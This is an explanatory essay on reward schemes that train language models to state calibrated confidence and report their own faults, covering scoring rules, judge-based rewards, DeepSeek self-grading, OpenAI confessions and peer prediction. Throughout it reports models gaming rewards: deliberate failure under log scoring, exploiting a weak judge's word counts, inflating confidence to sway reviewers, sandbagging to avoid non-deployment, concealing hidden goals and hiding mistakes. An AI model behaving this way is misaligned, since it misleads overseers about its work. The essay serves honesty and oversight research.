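The second term of the Brier average, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty that remains even when the policy states its confidence honestly. It is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A policy that can't get every answer right can therefore easily bring this term to zero by making every answer wrong. Gibberish with a stated confidence of 0 incurs no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success incurs a penalty of 0.24.

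In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then continued training with only the Brier penalty. Accuracy and calibration error both fell to 0% because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

One solution is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model write its answer first and then state its confidence in a separate step. Training with a logarithmic scoring rule updated only the confidence step, so it never reinforced a bad answer, but it also did nothing to improve the answers.

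### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues wanted to train accuracy and confidence together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. An honest policy then earns on average

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The average reward rises with accuracy, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. Raising that chance from 60% to 70% increases the average reward from 0.36 to 0.49, while failing deliberately earns 0.

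Some proper scoring rules can reward a model more for an answer that is sure to be wrong than for a real attempt. With the log rule, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right earns an average of *p* + *p* log(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is about −0.31 when *p* is 30%. It would earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty causes a milder version of the same problem.

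| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, deliberate failure pays more than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, derive a general condition that amounts to checking that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the policy can state. A small change in stated confidence barely affects an honest policy's average reward, so the benefit of greater accuracy is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, at the confidence the policy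 states. The check uses the lowest confidence because this difference is smallest there.

At a confidence of 0, RLCR gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it passes. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so that reward fails. The log score also fails, but a designer can fix it by multiplying it by about 0.19 and setting a minimum confidence of about 0.5%.

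Tan and colleagues also show that these rewards are equivalent to a collection of bets, an idea they take from Kalai and colleagues. Each bet has a threshold *t*. A right answer wins 1, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and skipping the bet earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so the bet is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. A model that states a confidence of 0.8 accepts every bet with a threshold below 0.8. With any non-negative weights on the bets, the model cannot raise its average reward by misreporting its confidence or failing on purpose.

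RLCR gives more weight to bets with low thresholds. Weighting all bets equally produces a different rule, which gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected reward under this rule by about 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by only 0.038. Under the Brier penalty, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04. The equal-weight rule may therefore suit a designer who worries more about inflated confidence than about excessive caution.

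### How well these rewards work in training

The table compares models with and without a reward for accurate confidence. The baseline for RLCR is a model trained only to answer correctly, and the baseline for Rewarding Doubt is the original model.

| Method and model | Questions | Accuracy without → with | ECE without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
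| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 52.4% → 52.8% | 0.36 → 0.13 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 66.9% → 68.3% | 0.32 → 0.09 |

Calibration improved in every case, with little change in accuracy. The baseline comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the baseline model never learned to state a confidence and the researchers had to prompt it for one. A harder comparison is with a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the baseline's answers were right. That model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, so RLCR still did slightly better and needed only one model.

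The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six datasets that the HotpotQA-trained model had not seen, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone. Training on TriviaQA with Rewarding Doubt reduced the ECE on medical questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but did not reduce it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it happened to get about 90% of those questions right. Because a single test can mislead in this way, designers should measure calibration on both easy and hard questions.

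One check for overconfidence needs no labels. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a policy gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions.

Damani and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether policies exploit the log score. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The RLCR model was right 34% of the time. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0%. But on HotpotQA, the log score reduced accuracy only to 59.5%, and the researchers saw no deliberate failure.

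Tan and colleagues did find it on realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some key paragraphs removed, and separately on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, nothing missing | One key paragraph missing | Both missing | DeepMath, easiest problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
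| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus repaired log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Equal-weight rule | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Under the two rewards that fail the test, the model gave up most often on questions it was likely to get wrong, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the unmodified HotpotQA, where it was right about two-thirds of the time, the log score lowered its accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy could miss the problem on the hardest questions.

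Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the rewards that pass the test as largely similar to accuracy under correctness alone. The equal-weight rule on DeepMath is a large exception. This may be because the rule gives little reward for small improvements on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward under correctness alone, 0.0075 under RLCR and about 0.004 under the equal-weight rule. Failing deliberately doesn't increase the reward under any of these, but RLCR and the equal-weight rule give the policy less incentive to learn. For tasks the policy can barely do, it may be safer to train the answers on correctness and train the confidence separately.

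The training algorithm can also undo a proper rule, as GRPO can when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Both research teams removed this division. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, and the policy states a confidence of 0.8 for half and 0.9 for the other half. RLCR gives them rewards of 0.96 and 0.99, and the division turns this small difference into multipliers of −1 and +1. If one of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong, it earns −0.81, which should push confidence down strongly. Before the division, the group with the wrong answer pushes the policy away from 0.9 about 14 times as hard as the all-right group pushes towards it. After the division, the all-right group's push is nearly three times as strong as the other group's. GRPO's standard formula can therefore teach overconfidence on questions the policy usually gets right, even with a strictly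 proper rule.

### Who decides whether the answer was right

These guarantees all assume that something outside the policy determines the outcome. If the policy grades its own answer, it can state a confidence of 1 and mark the answer correct. RLCR then gives it the maximum reward, 1 − 0 = 1, whatever the answer.

Using a model judge's verdicts as labels creates the same problem less obviously. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could use such a judge where no answer key exists. But a proper scoring rule trains the policy to predict whatever label it receives, so its stated confidence would be the chance that the judge accepts the answer. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge eventually accepted 94% of answers when only 20% were right. A policy trained on those verdicts would score best by stating an average confidence of 0.94. It would look perfectly calibrated against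 the judge but overstate its accuracy by 0.74 against the answer key.

Adding RLCR's correctness reward would make the problem worse, because it would reward any answer the judge accepts. Even if the policy honestly predicted the judge's verdicts, it would earn more by making its wrong answers more convincing. With majority votes as labels, the policy would learn to predict how often its answers agree with each other. A low calibration error therefore shows that confidence tracks correctness only if the outcomes used to measure it come from ground truth.

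### When a forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Grading against an answer key satisfies it, but a human reviewer who can see the policy's stated confidence may let it influence the grade.

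Suppose the policy states the chance that a summary will pass review, and confident statements sway the reviewer. If the policy states *c*, the summary passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5*c*. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because stating it gives the summary a 60% chance of passing. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24. Stating 1.0 raises the chance of passing to 80% and lowers the average penalty to 0.20. The policy therefore scores best by stating 1.0, which manipulates the reviewer and is also wrong, since the summary still fails 20% of the time. When RLCR's reward for passing is included, the average total reward is 0.36 for the honest forecast and 0.60 for the exaggerated one.

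The policy gains because a higher chance of passing makes the outcome easier to predict. At the honest forecast, the penalty is 0.16 for a pass and 0.36 for a failure. Stating slightly higher confidence hardly affects the forecast's accuracy, but it makes a pass, and therefore the smaller penalty, more likely.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that this problem is general. It calls a forecast *performative* if it can influence the outcome, and honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast where another forecast scores better, even when changing the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount, as in the review example. If the scoring rule is smooth and the forecast's influence varies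 smoothly at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

They also bound the error. For the Brier rule and a yes/no outcome, their bound implies that the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half the strength of the influence. In the review example, the influence is 0.5, so the error can't exceed 0.25, and it is 0.20. If each 10-point rise in stated confidence moved the outcome's probability by only 1 point, the error would be at most 5 points. When influence is limited, a designer can choose other rules that make the error as small as desired for yes/no outcomes, but no rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes.

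Honesty may not be enough either. In the paper's example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match it. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average Brier penalty of 0.09, so the rule doesn't favour the one that makes a run less likely.

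*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds, using a model that includes audits, that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation. It constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem. Another option is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that forecasts are honest when they are the best response to outcomes treated as fixed. In the review example, a forecast of 1.0 produces an 80% pass rate. If each round fits the forecast to the previous round's pass rate, the forecast falls to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and approaches the honest 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead rewards the forecast after it has influenced the outcome.

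When a model grades itself, the simplest solution is to hide the stated confidence from the judge, whether human or model. A judge that sees "I am 99% sure" may be more likely to mark the answer correct, and the policy would then receive a higher reward for saying it.

### Using a judge's probability as the reward

A judge, rather than the policy, can also state the probability that an answer is right. If the judge is calibrated, meaning that answers it scores 0.8 are right 80% of the time and likewise for other scores, its average score equals the policy's accuracy. A rise in the average score then reflects a real improvement, as long as the judge stays calibrated on the policy's changing answers.

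In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge can do this. Their frozen, reference-free judge, built on Qwen3.8-27B, gives a probability that a maths answer is right without writing any text. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, which removes any preference for the first option.

A two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then adjusts the probability. It changes a raw probability of 0.80 to about 0.71. The fitting method is equivalent to choosing the parameters that give the best average log score. The log rule is safe here because the judge can't choose which answers it receives.

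They used this probability as the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 maths problems. For comparison, an ordinary judge used the same underlying model, question and labels, but took its probability from the model's usual next-word predictions.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE on the policy's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
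| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated judge had about half the error of the ordinary judge, and training with it worked about as well as training with the answer key. The 1.3-point difference in accuracy between the two judges could easily be noise.

The experiment is weaker evidence about inflation. Both judges scored answers too low on average throughout training, the calibrated judge by 4–6 points and the ordinary one by 9–13. Neither judge's scores inflated, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration prevents inflation. It was also much shorter than the run in which Su's formatting trick appeared. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one small policy on maths, with a single run per reward and a far larger judge that their own company had built.

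Calibration was worse on hard problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were right. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%. A policy trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%, but that difference could also be noise.

The adjustment was originally fitted to labels from a mix of easy and hard problems, so it did not suit a set where most answers were wrong. A similar problem appeared with code, where only 74% of programs were right when the judge's raw probability was above 0.9, compared with 87% of maths answers. Refitting the adjustment with 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose the same remedy for hard maths problems but have not yet tested it. A designer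 using such a judge should label fresh answers from the policy during training, especially on problems it usually fails, and refit the adjustment when the judge's probabilities no longer match the results.

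## Paying a model to report its own faults

A developer can learn from a stated probability how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not what is wrong with it. Developers can ask a model to describe the faults in its own work, though it may have no incentive to do so accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model asked to write a mathematical proof and then assess it. The model tended to call its proof correct even when a separate model easily found flaws.

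Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek responded by making accurate self-assessment part of the reward. A month later, in December 2025, OpenAI published a different design, in which the model reports its faults in a second output that has a separate reward.

### Training a model to find real faults

Proofs often have no final answer for a program to check, but mathematicians can mark them. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a *verifier*, a model that lists the faults in a proof before marking it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians' mark.

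This reward ignores the list of faults. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct mark of 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the mark. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward became

reward = accuracy of the mark × quality of the analysis

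where the meta-verifier scores the quality from 0 to 1. The right mark with an invented fault now earns little or nothing.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier produced both quality scores, and its score was also part of the reward, so some of the rise could be inflation. Mathematicians' ratings of the later analyses would show whether it is. In the later *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier scores each analysis by its agreement with experts' findings, which ties the reward to ground truth.

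### Making the policy grade its own proof

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, writes a proof followed by an analysis of its faults and a self-grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier marks the proof, and the meta-verifier's standard applies to the analysis. The reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the analysis)

The accuracy of the self-grade is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's mark. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

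| Verifier's mark | Self-grade of 0 | Self-grade of 0.5 | Self-grade of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (flawed) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A flawed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the policy grades it honestly and 0 if the policy calls it perfect. Fixing the flaw before submitting the proof raises the reward to 1, which encourages the policy to look for its own mistakes.

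The formula also avoids rewarding deliberate failure. A blank proof with an honest grade of 0 earns 0.24. A real attempt that is correct with probability *p*, and otherwise worth 0, earns 0.24 + 0.52*p* on average, even if the policy grades it 0. The attempt earns more because the proof carries more weight than the self-grade.

The self-grade doesn't show how confident the policy is, because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. If a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, the policy gets the most reward by stating the more likely grade.

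When all three marks are possible, the best self-grade is the median, which may be the least likely mark. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of a 0, a 25% chance of a 0.5 and a 35% chance of a 1. The average error is 0.475 for a self-grade of 0, 0.375 for 0.5 and 0.525 for 1, so the policy should state 0.5.

### Faults the verifier misses

The policy earns a reward when its self-grade matches the verifier's mark, even if that mark is wrong. Suppose the verifier gives a flawed proof full marks. The policy earns 1 if it also calls the proof perfect, but only 0.76 if it describes the fault and grades the proof 0. The reward stays at 0.76 even if the meta-verifier confirms that the fault is real, because the formula multiplies the score for the quality of the analysis by the score for self-grade accuracy, which is zero here.

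If the policy knows about a fatal fault that the verifier catches with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.24*q* + 0.76(1 − *q*) for admitting the fault and 1 − *q* for denying it. Admitting it is better only when *q* is above one half. The prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only for faults the verifier finds. The policy also started as a copy of the verifier, so the two may overlook the same faults.

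As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the marking in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the fault is real.
3. The proof gets the lowest mark that any analysis gave it, if enough analyses with that mark pass the vote. It gets a 1 if no reported fault passes. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

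This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with expert judgement. Repeating the analysis helps with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a one in ten chance of detecting a fault, and the analyses are independent, all 32 will miss it only about 3% of the time. With a one in a thousand chance, that rises to about 97%. When all the analyses miss a fault, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of fault.

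*AdvancedMathBench* also accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. This makes it more likely that a sound proof will be rejected, a problem the meta-verifier's votes help to avoid. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs and the errors are independent, eight checks will reject about a third of them.

The best evidence for DeepSeek's method comes from contest problems, because mathematicians marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

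These results required a large search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically identified real faults in its own work. Its self-criticism therefore tracked quality fairly well, but the experiments don't separate the effect of rewarding self-grades from the effects of a good verifier and a lot of computing.

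### A second output rewarded only for honesty

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write *confessions*. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a system message prompts the model to write this report after it has answered. The report lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

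A separate judge scores the model's report on its own faults for completeness and accuracy. This score is decoupled from the reward for the answer and doesn't affect it. If the model cheats on a coding task and then admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and did not use those examples to train the answers.

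The judge has no ground truth and can make mistakes, so the model might learn to deceive it in confessions too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty earns a higher reward than lying only if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false ones. If it accepts honest confessions 90% of the time and false denials 50% of the time, honesty earns an average reward of 0.9 and lying earns 0.5.

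They expect this to hold because an admission directs the judge to the evidence. Suppose a model invents a quotation in a news summary. If it admits this, the judge only has to search the article for the quotation. If it instead claims that the article supports every detail, the judge has to check every detail to catch the lie.

But the comparison also depends on how often a false denial succeeds. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* points out that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original answer. If a fault is so subtle that the judge accepts 95% of denials, admitting it earns more reward than denying it only if the judge accepts more than 95% of admissions. The condition is therefore most likely to fail on subtle faults, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to find by other means.

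### What happened when OpenAI tested confessions

OpenAI tested the condition by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting wrong answers, but the model confessed to more of its failures, eventually nearly all of them.

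This is a favourable case, since even a weak judge can count the words in one sentence once the model identifies it as wrong. OpenAI's researchers also didn't run the experiment without the confession reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement that reward caused.

In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers on average. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%.

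*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a more detailed breakdown for five tests of hallucination, meaning made-up facts. These four outcomes cover about 95% of the answers:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations. About 22% of its confessions were false, which matters to a developer who sends every confessed fault to a human reviewer. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

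Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

The exception was a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), where confessions got worse. The researchers told the model they wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. A judge can check an answer more easily than a motive, so the reward may favour admitting the error and leaving out the reason.

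### Whether the training makes a model more honest

The training may have made GPT-5 Thinking's confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. OpenAI's tests encouraged the model to misbehave but gave it no clear reason to lie afterwards. It already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among its missed confessions either before or after. More thorough confessions are useful, but these results provide little evidence of how the method would work on a model that has a reason to hide something.

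The improvement probably wasn't limited to scoring well with the training judge, because the tests used different judging instructions about specific misbehaviour. But longer reports might still have scored higher by mentioning more possible faults. In some tests, the model also became slightly more likely to confess when it had done nothing wrong.

A small independent reproduction suggests that being able to check an answer matters a great deal. It trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on a similar word-counting task, with a smaller model judging the answers. Confessions became more honest, but two features made this result easier to obtain. A program scored the confessions against the actual word counts, and the prompt asked the model to write a count after each sentence, so the model didn't discover the trick by itself.

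The model's honesty held up when prompts said that a reviewer preferred confident answers or that failures would count against the model. But when a prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures. In separate tests on models without confession training, making them number every word before reporting removed most of the false reports. Those models had mostly failed to check their work.

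*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) provides a stronger test of honesty by starting with a model that lies. It uses *self-report fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example conversations instead of a reward. The training set has 770 examples, made from 385 school-level questions that each have a right and a wrong answer. In each example, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

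Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the goal secret. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when questioning catches every hidden goal without false alarms. The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. After the training it scored 0.98, and further questions recovered 28–100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. But the goal was written in the model's instructions, so it may be easier to report than a tendency the model acquired in training.

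The method also made the model's answers less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in 2026 that a model trained this way got wrong 48% of the factual questions that the original model could answer correctly, because half of the training examples teach it to give wrong answers. Using the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers reduced this to 11%, but the honesty then transferred poorly when the model was told to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. Under those instructions, the model trained on its own errors confessed only 5 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 48 points for the model trained on outside errors.

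Confession training also uses the model's own faults, so this result is a reason to test whether the honesty it teaches extends to new situations. The same weakness may not apply to OpenAI's method, because that method uses reinforcement learning and the evidence comes from one model, GPT-4.1, and mostly from single training runs.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights. Developers switch these weights off while the model answers, so training the reporter can't affect the answers.

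Giving a model a separate place to report may not help much. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) asked an untrained model to fill in a structured self-report alongside its answer, and the report mirrored the answer. In an Anthropic study summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, training a model to be honest raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Training a separate honest persona worked less well than these simpler methods.

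### Choosing between the two designs

DeepSeek's design penalizes the policy for faults and rewards it for admitting them, while OpenAI's never penalizes an admission. The difference matters most when the judge grading the answer misses a fault. Under DeepSeek's formula, admitting that fault lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76. With OpenAI's confession training, the model keeps the full reward for its answer and can get more by admitting the fault, provided the confession judge can confirm it.

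DeepSeek's design suits tasks with a verifier that catches most faults, because the self-grade encourages the policy to find and fix mistakes before it finishes. Confessions come too late to improve the answer, but they are more useful for showing how a policy is exploiting its judge, so they are worth collecting during any run with a weak judge.

Rewarding confessions only works if developers don't penalise the model for what it confesses. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1, an accepted report earns another 1, and the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time and false denials 50% of the time. If developers cancel the answer's reward whenever the model confesses, confessing earns 0.9 on average and denying earns 1.5. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour favours both models that behave well and models that hide their bad behaviour. It is safer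 to use a confession to find the flaw in the judge, then fix the judge for every answer, whether or not the model confessed.

Neither design reveals faults that the model doesn't know about. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about everything on the form and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They also suggest reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, which has no fixed format and may reveal such problems.

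Confessions also don't prevent misbehaviour in the answer itself, which remains a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

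## Peer prediction, or scoring an answer by what it reveals about others

A judge can check a confession that points to a specific mistake, but can often check a grade only by comparing it with another grade. *Peer prediction* scores a report by what it reveals about other reports, without using ground truth. Researchers developed it for people who rate products, label images or mark each other's essays, and some now apply it to language models.

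### Why paying graders to agree fails

Suppose two graders mark summaries as good or bad, and 80% of the summaries are good. Each grader is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The designer has no answer key, so each grader earns a reward of 1 whenever their marks match. This is *output agreement*, one of the simplest schemes covered in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025).

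Two honest graders who are each right 80% of the time match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If both say "good" about everything, they always match, so constant praise gets an average score of 1, compared with 0.68 for honest grading.

Honesty isn't clearly the best choice even when the other grader is honest. A grader who thinks a summary is bad must also consider that most summaries are good. In this example, the grader's own judgment and the high share of good summaries cancel out, so the other grader is equally likely to say "good" or "bad", and reporting the fault scores no higher than hiding it. The incentive to hide faults grows as the answers improve. If 90% of summaries were good, the other grader would say "good" 62% of the time in this situation, and hiding the fault would score higher.

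*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement discourages the buyer from complaining.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) fixes this by using several tasks. A grader earns 1 for matching the other grader on a summary they both marked, and loses 1 if their mark on a second summary matches the other grader's mark on a third. The second and third summaries are unrelated, so the chance of a match between them depends only on how often the graders use each mark.

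An honest grader marks a summary "good" 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so two honest marks on unrelated summaries match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of the time.

| What both graders do | Matches on the same summary | Matches on unrelated summaries | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade honestly | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "good" at random, 80% of the time | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
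| Swap "good" and "bad" | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.115 |

The subtraction makes a match on a rare mark worth more. A grader who sees a fault still expects the other to say "good" or "bad" with equal probability. But the other grader says "bad" only 32% of the time overall, so reporting the fault earns 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 on average, while hiding it earns 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18.

The last row of the table shows that the score can't detect when both graders swap the labels. A few summaries with known marks would reveal the swap.

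If both graders have accuracy *p* and a share *g* of the summaries is good, honest grading earns

2 × (2*p* − 1)² × *g* × (1 − *g*)

An honest grader's average reward shrinks as more of the summaries are good, and is only 0.034 when 95% are. The reward is also noisy, because each score is −1, 0 or 1. It takes about 140 scores for the average to be two standard errors above zero when 80% of summaries are good, and about 1,500 when 95% are.

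Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful grading is an equilibrium, meaning that no grader gains by changing strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium gives graders a higher reward. This holds even if the graders differ in accuracy. Honest grading becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task also has some chance, however small, of being marked honestly by a trusted grader who is right more than half the time. The designer doesn't need to know which grader is trusted.

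The proof assumes that graders don't know who their partners are and so can't collude. Graders might also agree on something other than quality. If half the summaries are long, two graders who report only whether each summary is long earn 0.5, more than four times the honest score.

### Grades with more than two levels

Simple subtraction can fail when graders use a longer scale, because neighbouring grades tend to occur together. Suppose two honest graders mark summaries as poor, fair or good, with these results:

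| | Second grader: poor | Second grader: fair | Second grader: good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First grader: poor | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| First grader: fair | 5% | 17% | 13% |
| First grader: good | 5% | 13% | 17% |

The two graders' marks match on 54% of summaries and would match on 33.5% of unrelated ones, so honest grading scores 0.205. If both graders say "good" whenever they mean "fair", the figures become 80% and 58% and the score rises to 0.22, which rewards them for ignoring a distinction they can see.

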